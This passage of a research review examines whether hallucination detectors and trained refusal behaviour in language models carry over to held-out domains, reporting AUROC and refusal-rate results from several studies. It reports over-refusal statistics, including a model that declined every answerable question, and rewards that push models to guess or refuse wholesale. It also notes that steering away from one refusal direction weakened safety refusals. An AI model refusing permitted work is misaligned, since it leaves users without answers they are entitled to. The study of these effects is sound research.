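They then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on four tasks (every task in the table except GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems). The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

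| Test | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia classifier ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, yet its probabilities for them were worse. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three sums that the model can do, and 0.10 and 0.05 to two that it can't. The order is perfect, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the average prediction is 0.18, although the model can do 60% of the sums, and the Brier score is

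(0.70² + 0.75² + 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.05²) / 5 = 0.34,

which is worse than always predicting 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues saw mostly this kind of error, with probabilities that were too low on new tasks. A small labelled sample from the new task would be enough to rescale them. On LAMBADA, rescaling would have improved the probabilities too, but it would not have changed the ranking, which was also poor.

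P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what a particular model has stored. To test this, the same researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different pretraining text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it alone had answered correctly than on the other's, but only by about 6 percentage points. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict what each model knew. Those for A did equally well whether they started from A or from B, while those for B did slightly better starting from B (0.872 against 0.846). P(IK) therefore seems to reflect mostly general difficulty, which may carry over to new domains without revealing much about the particular model.

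### Reading the question before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the model unchanged and read its activation h at the last token of the question, before it produced an answer. They averaged the activations for TriviaQA questions that the model got right and for those it got wrong, and used the difference as a direction:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

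score = w · (h − μ) / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. They compared this with a classifier that saw only the question, through a text encoder from OpenAI. The table averages their AUROC scores over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Typical question | Direction from activations | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 |
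| Cities | Which country is Hungerford in? | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Notable people | What year was Thabo Mbeki born? | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Olympic medals | Who won a given event in 1948? | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | What is 5 plus 2? | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | A word problem in several steps | 0.56 | 0.57 |

As in Seo and colleagues' test on ParaRel, the text-only classifier did well on familiar kinds of question but lost much of its advantage on unfamiliar ones. The results for cities, people and medals are better evidence than most because each set asks for a single relation, so a predictor can't succeed just by learning which relations are easy.

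These results are weaker evidence about entity types, because TriviaQA covers all sorts of people and places, so the new sets changed the wording and the relation more than the kind of entity. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted the direction on one of the narrow sets instead, it carried over only in some cases. The directions from different narrow sets were mostly at right angles, with a few exceptions, such as cities and people. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, since 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as all 48,540. Variety seems to matter more, because a direction fitted on varied questions can't rely on a cue that works for only one kind of question.

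Some of the models answered "I don't know" without being instructed to, and those questions had the lowest scores, below other wrong answers. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But one of its highest-scoring errors was also about a famous person, A. A. Milne, whose birth it put in 1892 instead of 1882. The direction may reflect how much the model can recall about a person, whether or not the answer is right.

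### Recall or truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* defends that interpretation for internal signals in general. Its clearest example is a model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago. Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the model is using something it has learned about him, just as it would for a correct answer. If the model says that an obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably learned nothing about her. The error about Johnston should therefore be easy to detect from the activations, while the error about Obama should be hard to detect.

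To separate the two kinds, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They labelled a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. They then trained and tested detectors on each kind separately. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B:

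| Signal | Correct answers or associated hallucinations | Correct answers or unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The labelling method guarantees some of this contrast. The associated group contains only wrong answers that depend on the name at least as much as an average correct answer does, so a detector based on attention to the name would distinguish them poorly from correct answers. However, page views show the same contrast, and they played no part in the labelling. The best probe also stayed well above chance on associated hallucinations, so the activations carry some information beyond recall about correctness, or at least about something that correlates with correctness.

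This matters for transfer because AUROC depends on what kinds of wrong answers a test contains. For the least popular subjects, almost every wrong answer was an unassociated hallucination. For the most popular, 34% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones. Even if one probe could match both of the best scores in the table, its AUROC would be 0.93 on the obscure subjects but only

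(34 × 0.93 + 14 × 0.69) / 48 = 0.86

on the popular ones. A probe could therefore lose 0.07 on a new domain merely because its entities are more famous.

The argument in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* fits most of the question-only results, though the paper doesn't hold out any domains. If a probe detects recall, it should work on both cities and people. It should do worse on Olympic medals, where the countries and the Games are all familiar and a wrong answer is likely to be a plausible country, and worse still on word problems, where errors often have nothing to do with recall. But predictors trained on trivia also did very well on simple arithmetic in both studies, even though "5 plus 2" contains no entity to recall anything about. A general signal of difficulty would explain that result better.

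### A detector for errors about familiar entities

If internal states mainly reflect recall, errors about entities the model knows well should be the hardest to detect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on such errors. In one question, the model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not in the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was in the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

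Their main tests used similar questions about scientists, but only where a separate check indicated that the model knew the facts. In 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on these questions, the model passed the check but repeated the error in at least five of six further tries. These errors resemble associated hallucinations, though nobody has run the same attention test on them.

Standard probes did badly here. On the scientist questions, three published kinds scored 0.57 to 0.73 for Llama. Tong and colleagues instead measured how the model's preference changes when parts of the question disappear. Let m be the log-likelihood per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Their detector works in these steps:

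1. Blank out each two-word piece s of the question in turn, and record the change u = m(full question) − m(question without s).
2. Delete the piece with the largest effect.
3. Repeat the first step on the shortened question.
4. Feed the results of both rounds, together with a summary of the activations, to a logistic regression.

The reasoning is that one misleading phrase often causes a wrong answer. Deleting "Warner Bros. Records" may make the model switch to Stewart. If it had correctly chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, deleting that clue would leave it without a clear answer.

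They fitted the detector on scientists and applied it unchanged to athletes, musicians and buildings. They used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC, scientists | AUROC, new types | Balanced accuracy, scientists | Balanced accuracy, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
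| Mistral 7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.739 | 0.679 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.778 | 0.671 |

For Llama and Mistral, the AUROC was higher on the new types than on scientists. Tong and colleagues suspect that the new questions were easier for the detector, because many of the athletes, musicians and buildings are prominent and the test included only questions where the model knew both candidates. They therefore don't conclude that moving to new types helps. Such selection can matter a great deal, since Llama's AUROC on the scientist questions was 0.910 with the knowledge check and 0.794 without it, a difference several times larger than the gain on new types.

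Balanced accuracy fell for all three models, so the cut-off carried over less well than the ranking. Similarly, P(IK) could rank sums well but give them the wrong probabilities. Mistral's results are another sign of this. Its AUROC was 0.872 on athletes, 0.860 on musicians and 0.856 on buildings, but only 0.850 on all three together. That can happen only if the scores aren't quite comparable between types, so that some wrong answers about one type score higher than right answers about another.

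The transfer was also uneven. With Qwen, the detector scored 0.911 on buildings but 0.724 on musicians, although musicians seem more similar to scientists than buildings do.

The standard probes scored between 0.47 and 0.68 on a shared set of Llama's answers about the new types. They had also scored poorly on scientists, so the kind of error probably lowered their scores more than the change of entity did. Activations can still help detect such errors, since a classifier that used Llama's activations for both candidate answers, without blanking out any words, scored 0.854 on the new types. The same approach scored only 0.695 for Mistral and 0.627 for Qwen, but adding the changes in activation caused by blanking out words raised all three scores to between 0.83 and 0.90.

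This qualifies the recall argument but doesn't overturn it. A single reading of the activations often can't distinguish a true recollection from a false one, but comparing two answers or interfering with the question can partly do so. The full detector is harder to use in practice because it needs a rival answer, which ordinary questions don't supply. A version without a rival answer scored 0.866 on scientists with Llama, compared with 0.902 for the full detector, but Tong and colleagues report no transfer scores for that version.

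An in-domain test can exaggerate the loss on new domains if questions about the same entity appear in both the training and test sets. A standard probe on Llama scored 0.904 when questions about the same scientist could appear in both sets, and 0.765 when each scientist appeared in only one. A score of 0.70 on a held-out domain would be a drop of 0.20 from the first score but only 0.065 from the second.

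### New subjects that are also new tasks

The strongest negative result comes from *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), which studies "hallucination neurons", a very small share of a model's neurons whose activity predicts errors. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied each neuron's activity by the size of its effect on the layer's output, then fitted a logistic regression to these values with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. They fitted a separate classifier in each of six domains and tested each one on all six, for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

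The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and the gap was clear for all five models. The table compares classifiers fitted on each domain itself with classifiers fitted on trivia.

| Domain | What the model had to do | Fitted on the same domain | Fitted on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer TriviaQA questions | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Choose the right legal holding from a list | 0.796 | 0.582 |
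| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a sentence | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Choose the answer to a school science question | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Ethics | Make a moral judgement about a situation | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Detect a security vulnerability | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi show that a detector trained on trivia isn't ready for legal or financial tasks. They also conclude that hallucination involves different neurons for different kinds of knowledge, but their domains differ in the task and the form of the answer as well as the subject. Only the trivia domain is an ordinary test of factual recall. In finance, for example, a "hallucination" is a misclassified sentence.

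Classifiers transferred best between law and science, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains need structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both tests are multiple-choice, so the classifiers could be relying on the same cues about how the model picks an option.

Some classifiers did much worse than chance on a new domain, such as one for Nemotron-4B that was fitted on code and scored an AUROC of 0.210 on ethics. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that the same neurons can predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. The neurons might instead track which answer the model gives. If a model answers "yes" too readily about vulnerabilities but is usually right when it answers "yes" about ethics, a classifier that detects "yes" and is fitted on the first domain would do worse than chance on the second.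 Some of the tests were also small. The smallest had 26 questions, and at that size a useless classifier's AUROC has a standard deviation of at least 0.115 around 0.5.

The choice of neurons was unstable even within a domain. Two classifiers fitted to the same data with different random seeds shared, on average, just under half of all the neurons that either had selected. The selection of different neurons for law and finance is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, and the poor transfer scores are the main evidence. Switching the neurons off barely changed how often the models made errors, so the neurons seem to indicate errors rather than cause them.

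Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, got a similar result with a different detector. They add a few trainable vectors to the input of a frozen model and train them jointly with a linear probe. This beat an ordinary probe in most tests within a single dataset. They also trained on two of three datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. Their method scored 0.625 on TriviaQA, 0.527 on medical exam questions and 0.516 on GSM8K, while an ordinary probe scored 0.512 to 0.568. They think this is probably because the datasets differ in the form of the answer and the type of error. TriviaQA requires a short answer, the medical exam a choice from a list, and GSM8K a worked solution.

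Training on two datasets did not provide enough variety here. When Kadavath and colleagues trained on four tasks instead of one, the score on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, though they fine-tuned an entire 52-billion-parameter model and one of the four tasks was arithmetic.

### What each study changed

| Study | Change between training and test | AUROC in-domain | AUROC held out |
|---|---|---|---|
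| Tong and colleagues, Llama | Entity type only | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, average | From varied trivia to one factual relation | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Tong and colleagues, Llama | From trivia to questions about a passage | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Kadavath and colleagues | From trivia to arithmetic, text completion, code or word problems | 0.86 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi, average | Subject, task and often the form of the answer | 0.78 | 0.56 |
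| Mrykhin and Malykh | Subject, task and the form of the answer | 0.52 to 0.88 (Qwen3 models) | 0.52 to 0.63 (Gemma 3 12B) |

Scores held up best when the questions kept their form and only the entities or relations changed. The table can't prove that keeping the form was the reason, because the models and detectors differ from row to row. The two rows for Tong and colleagues are easier to compare because they use the same model and the same detector design. When the detector was fitted on scientists, its score didn't fall on athletes, musicians or buildings. When it was fitted on trivia, its score fell to 0.71 on DROP, a test of questions about a passage that often require counting or calculation. The same design scored 0.92 on DROP when fitted on DROP itself, so the test isn't inherently hard for it.

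A more direct test would vary the subject and the form of the answer separately. A researcher could train a detector on short factual questions about films, then test it on short factual questions about medicines and on multiple-choice questions about films. If it worked on the medicines but failed on the multiple-choice questions, the form of the answer would be the main obstacle, and developers could use a detector trained on films for short factual questions about medicines. If it failed on the medicines but worked on the multiple-choice questions, developers would need labelled examples from every field.

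## Whether learned refusal carries over to held-out categories

Developers can train a model to decline questions it can't answer, instead of attaching a detector to it. In categories left out of this training, the model may still invent answers, or it may refuse questions it could have answered, an error called over-refusal.

A test of learned refusal needs two numbers, the hallucination rate on questions the model can't answer and the refusal rate on questions it can. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to read a passage and answer a question about a particular period, or to reply "No Answer" if the question had no answer. When half of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused all 322 unanswerable test questions, for a hallucination rate of 0%, but it also refused all 2,544 answerable ones.

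Subtracting one refusal rate from the other gives a useful summary. Call it the refusal gap:

refusal gap = share of unanswerable questions refused − share of answerable questions refused.

The gap between a model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions is about zero if the model always refuses, never refuses or refuses at random, and 100 points if it is perfect. When Zhou and colleagues kept the dataset's natural mix, in which 12.4% of training questions were unanswerable, the model refused 38% of the unanswerable test questions and 9% of the answerable ones, a gap of 29 points.

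### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to state whether they were sure of an answer. A base model first answered each training question once. In the training data, the researchers then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They fine-tuned the model on these examples.

Labels based on a single answer are rough, since a model that guesses at random will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The "unsure" examples also include the correct answer, so the training data contains facts that are new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues later found that training on such facts is harmful, but mostly after many passes through the data, and R-Tuning used only one.

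Zhang and colleagues used ParaRel and MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects. For each, they trained on the first half of the categories and held out the rest. They ranked the answers by confidence and computed average precision, which is the accuracy of the ranking down to each correct answer, averaged over the correct answers. If a model's ranking goes right, wrong, right, its average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. These are the scores on held-out categories, in percent:

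| Base model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons, by a wide margin for the largest model. Zhang and colleagues also trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on a sixth, where R-Tuning again scored higher. They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task.

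The table supports this only partly. On ParaRel, LLaMA-13B's advantage is large mainly because ordinary fine-tuning worked much worse for it than for LLaMA-7B. The 3B model scores at chance level on MMLU. Average precision also rises when a model simply gets more answers right, and it doesn't measure the hallucination rate or over-refusal.

### CASAL: training one layer to refuse

CASAL, the method of Yang and colleagues, works on activations instead of example answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the steps are:

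1. Sort the training questions into known and unknown, using the seven-out-of-ten rule.
2. Record the activation a at the last token of each question, in layer 16 of 32.
3. Average these activations for the known questions (μ_known) and the unknown ones (μ_unknown), and take the difference v = μ_unknown − μ_known.
4. Set a target for each question: a + 4v if it is unknown, and a − 4v if it is known.
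5. Train part of layer 16 to output these targets, by minimising the squared distance between output and target.
6. Put the trained weights back into the model.

Suppose activations were single numbers, averaging 1 for known questions and 3 for unknown ones, so that v = 2. A known question at 1.5 would get the target −6.5 and an unknown one at 2.5 would get 10.5, so the training would push two nearby activations far apart.

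After training, new questions come without labels marking whether the model knows the answer, so the layer has to use its input to determine whether to steer toward answering or refusing. In effect, it combines a probe with steering. Whether refusal carries over to films therefore depends on whether the signal learned from trivia also separates known from unknown facts about films.

CASAL's training data contains no written refusals. The method probably works because Llama already refuses about half of the trivia questions it can't answer, so pushing it towards the "unknown" average makes refusal more likely. The method might do much less for the Bielik models, which almost never refused.

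CASAL trains in two to five minutes on one GPU. With 640 examples, it matched or beat three standard methods trained on 12,800: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). SFT trains a model to imitate example responses. DPO uses pairs of a better and a worse response. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

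Yang and colleagues ran three transfer tests. Each cell below shows the percentage of unknown questions on which the model hallucinated, then the percentage of known questions it refused, both measured on the held-out data.

| Method | TriviaQA, Wikipedia part to web part | PopQA, group 1 to group 2 | TriviaQA to players, films, cities and songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.7 / 7.9 | 74.4 / 18.2 | 50.7 / 12.9 |
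| SFT | 35.4 / 15.1 | 24.0 / 20.9 | 23.1 / 29.8 |
| DPO | 33.8 / 16.3 | 24.9 / 19.2 | 18.3 / 22.0 |
| GRPO | 33.1 / 18.1 | 24.2 / 21.1 | 12.8 / 17.3 |
| CASAL | 32.4 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 19.1 | 11.7 / 13.8 |

Within TriviaQA, only part of the benefit carried over. CASAL cut hallucination from 48.2% to 20.5% on the Wikipedia questions used for training, but only from 50.7% to 32.4% on the web questions. Its refusal gap grew by 29 points on the Wikipedia questions and 15 on the web questions. The other three methods lost slightly more of their benefit, so the weakness isn't specific to CASAL.

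In the PopQA test, CASAL's hallucination rate was almost the same in the training group (22.5%) and the held-out group (23.4%). Yang and colleagues don't say how they formed the groups. The untrained model's rates were also nearly identical in both groups, even though PopQA's relations differ widely in difficulty. This suggests that the split was random. If so, the result provides little evidence about whether refusal carries over to new categories.

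The third test is closest to a change of entity type. CASAL's hallucination rate there was 11.7%, lower than the 18.2% on the trivia it was trained on. But the untrained model's figures for this test look wrong. Its hallucination rate (50.74%) and its accuracy on known questions (95.82%) match the figures for TriviaQA's web questions to two decimal places, and elsewhere the paper gives its accuracy on the entity dataset as 88.59%. This may be a copying error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

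The comparison between trained models doesn't depend on those figures. CASAL and GRPO had similar hallucination rates, given GRPO's error margin of 4.2 points, while SFT and DPO did worse on both measures. But the paper reports only one rate for all four entity types. Films make up 43% of the unknown questions in the full dataset, so the average could hide a poor result on cities. TriviaQA is varied, so few of the test's entity types are likely to have been entirely new.

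The scoring also adds some error. A response counted as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "do not have information" or "difficult to", and as correct if it contained the right answer. In the first PopQA group, the untrained model "refused" 19% of the known questions and got 91% right. These add up to 110%, so at least 10% of its responses to known questions counted as both. The refusal rates therefore overstate over-refusal.

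The hallucination rates may also be too low because a response can count as a refusal based on its opening phrase alone. When asked for the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, the trained model once replied that it had no information, then described another duke of Nemours, with dates. This response was counted as a refusal.

### Time-sensitive questions

Zhou and colleagues report much poorer transfer. They trained on TimeQA, which includes questions such as who Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered Pierre Fabre, but the dataset lists him as her husband only from 1968 to 1974, so the model should have refused.

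They then tested the trained models on other kinds of questions. In SQuAD v2, each question is about a passage, and some can't be answered from it. For MMLU, they removed the correct option from 12% of the questions, making those unanswerable, and a wrong option from the rest. The refusal rates below are calculated from their published counts for models trained on the easier half of TimeQA.

| Qwen2.5 model | SQuAD v2, unanswerable | SQuAD v2, answerable | MMLU, unanswerable | MMLU, answerable |
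|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 83% | 71% | 8% | 6% |
| 1.5B, SFT | 69% | 45% | 12% | 8% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 7B, before training | 13% | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| 7B, SFT | 69% | 22% | 17% | 5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalise. That fits the MMLU results and the reinforcement-learning model, which almost stopped refusing. But the conclusion is too pessimistic about SFT's results on SQuAD v2, where the 7B model's refusal gap grew from 11 to 47 points. The 1.5B model's gap also grew, from 11 to 23 points, because its over-refusal fell even more than its refusal of unanswerable questions.

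The reward helps explain why reinforcement learning produced such extreme behaviour. An exact answer earned 2 points and a correct refusal 1, while a wrong refusal or an answer to an unanswerable question earned nothing. Let p be the share of unanswerable questions and c the share of the others that the model answers exactly. Ignoring partial credit for similar wording, the average rewards are

always refusing: p

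always answering: 2c(1 − p).

With the natural mix of questions (p = 0.124), always answering does better than always refusing once c exceeds 7%. With the balanced mix (p = 0.5), c has to exceed 50%. A weak model therefore has a strong incentive to guess under the natural mix and to refuse everything under the balanced one.

### Refusing and explaining what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also used GRPO, but with a different reward. The model earned 0.3 points for a correct refusal, plus 0.7 if it also identified what made the question unanswerable, such as the undefined y in a question asking for x² + y. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for refusing an answerable question.

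The penalty mostly made the model refuse less often. With it, the model refused 68% of unanswerable questions, down from 82%, and 20% of answerable ones, down from 36%. The gap between the two rates was almost the same, at 48 points with the penalty and 46 without, but accuracy on answerable questions was 11 points higher with the penalty.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 4,600 worked examples from eight domains, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only. The table gives refusal rates before the first stage and after the second for three of the eight domains and three held-out sets.

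| Questions | In the training domains? | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | Growth of the refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 6.4% to 68.6% | 4.5% to 0.4% | 66 points |
| Reading comprehension | Yes | 2.5% to 76.0% | 23.5% to 29.0% | 68 points |
| World knowledge | Yes | 20.5% to 58.5% | 21.5% to 39.0% | 21 points |
| PopQA | No | 35.8% to 60.6% | 8.6% to 12.0% | 21 points |
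| Carnatic music | No | 39.7% to 45.5% | 35.4% to 38.9% | 2 points |
| MMLU | No | 15.0% to 14.6% | 4.6% to 2.6% | 2 points |

The gap grew as much on PopQA as on world knowledge, although only world knowledge was in the training data. Over-refusal also reduced accuracy on world knowledge, where the model refused 39% of the answerable questions and its accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.0%. Liang and colleagues write that training raised refusals on MMLU, but their figures show a slight fall.

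They also report that refusals on SelfAware's unanswerable questions rose from 82% to 91%, but they give no refusal rate for its answerable ones.

### Method, format or kind of ignorance

These three studies from 2025 and 2026 all used GRPO but got different results, so the choice of training algorithm doesn't explain the difference. In the CASAL study, which used GRPO as a baseline, refusal learned with GRPO transferred well from trivia to questions about players, films, cities and songs. Refusal also transferred to PopQA in Abstain-R1, but it hardly transferred at all in the TimeQA study. The reward and the mix of training questions probably matter more.

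Answer format also seems to matter. After SFT on TimeQA, refusal carried over much better to SQuAD v2, which also asks questions about a passage, than to multiple-choice questions. But format can't explain all of the variation, because Abstain-R1's three held-out sets are all multiple-choice, and it improved far more on PopQA than on the other two.

The studies also test different kinds of ignorance. CASAL was trained and tested on facts that the model had failed to recall. Whether a TimeQA question is answerable depends on its passage, whatever the model has stored. In the altered MMLU questions, a model can notice that the correct option is missing only if it knows the answer or can rule out every remaining option, so training it to notice gaps in its memory may help little. CASAL's good results may be partly due to training and testing on the same kind of ignorance, but no study has varied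 that factor on its own.

### One refusal signal or several

In November 2026, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for refusing inside one model, Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of questions that share a template and differ only in what should trigger the refusal:

| Reason to refuse | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
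| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (fabricated) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Safety | How to pick a lock on a front door | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

For each reason, they computed a direction from 64 pairs, much as CASAL does. Adding a direction in the middle layers increased refusals, and subtracting it reduced them. Directions computed from unrelated sets of questions had weaker effects, which suggests that matching the wording removed some irrelevant differences.

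The three directions overlapped only slightly. The cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so some overlap is probably real. But even at a cosine of 0.19, only about 4% (0.19²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

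This small overlap fits the finding that refusal learned for one kind of ignorance may not help much with another. The evidence is indirect, because Itai and colleagues steered models that were already trained instead of training them to refuse. They studied only two small models, tested the directions on pairs built in the same way, and used only made-up names to represent missing knowledge. They did not test whether the same direction works for real but obscure entities or for entity types outside the 64 pairs.

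Even a small overlap can have practical effects. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, the model invented an actress for a fictitious film character it had previously been unsure about. When they subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, the model refused fewer harmful requests. They warn that an intervention meant to reduce over-refusal could accidentally weaken a model's safety refusals.
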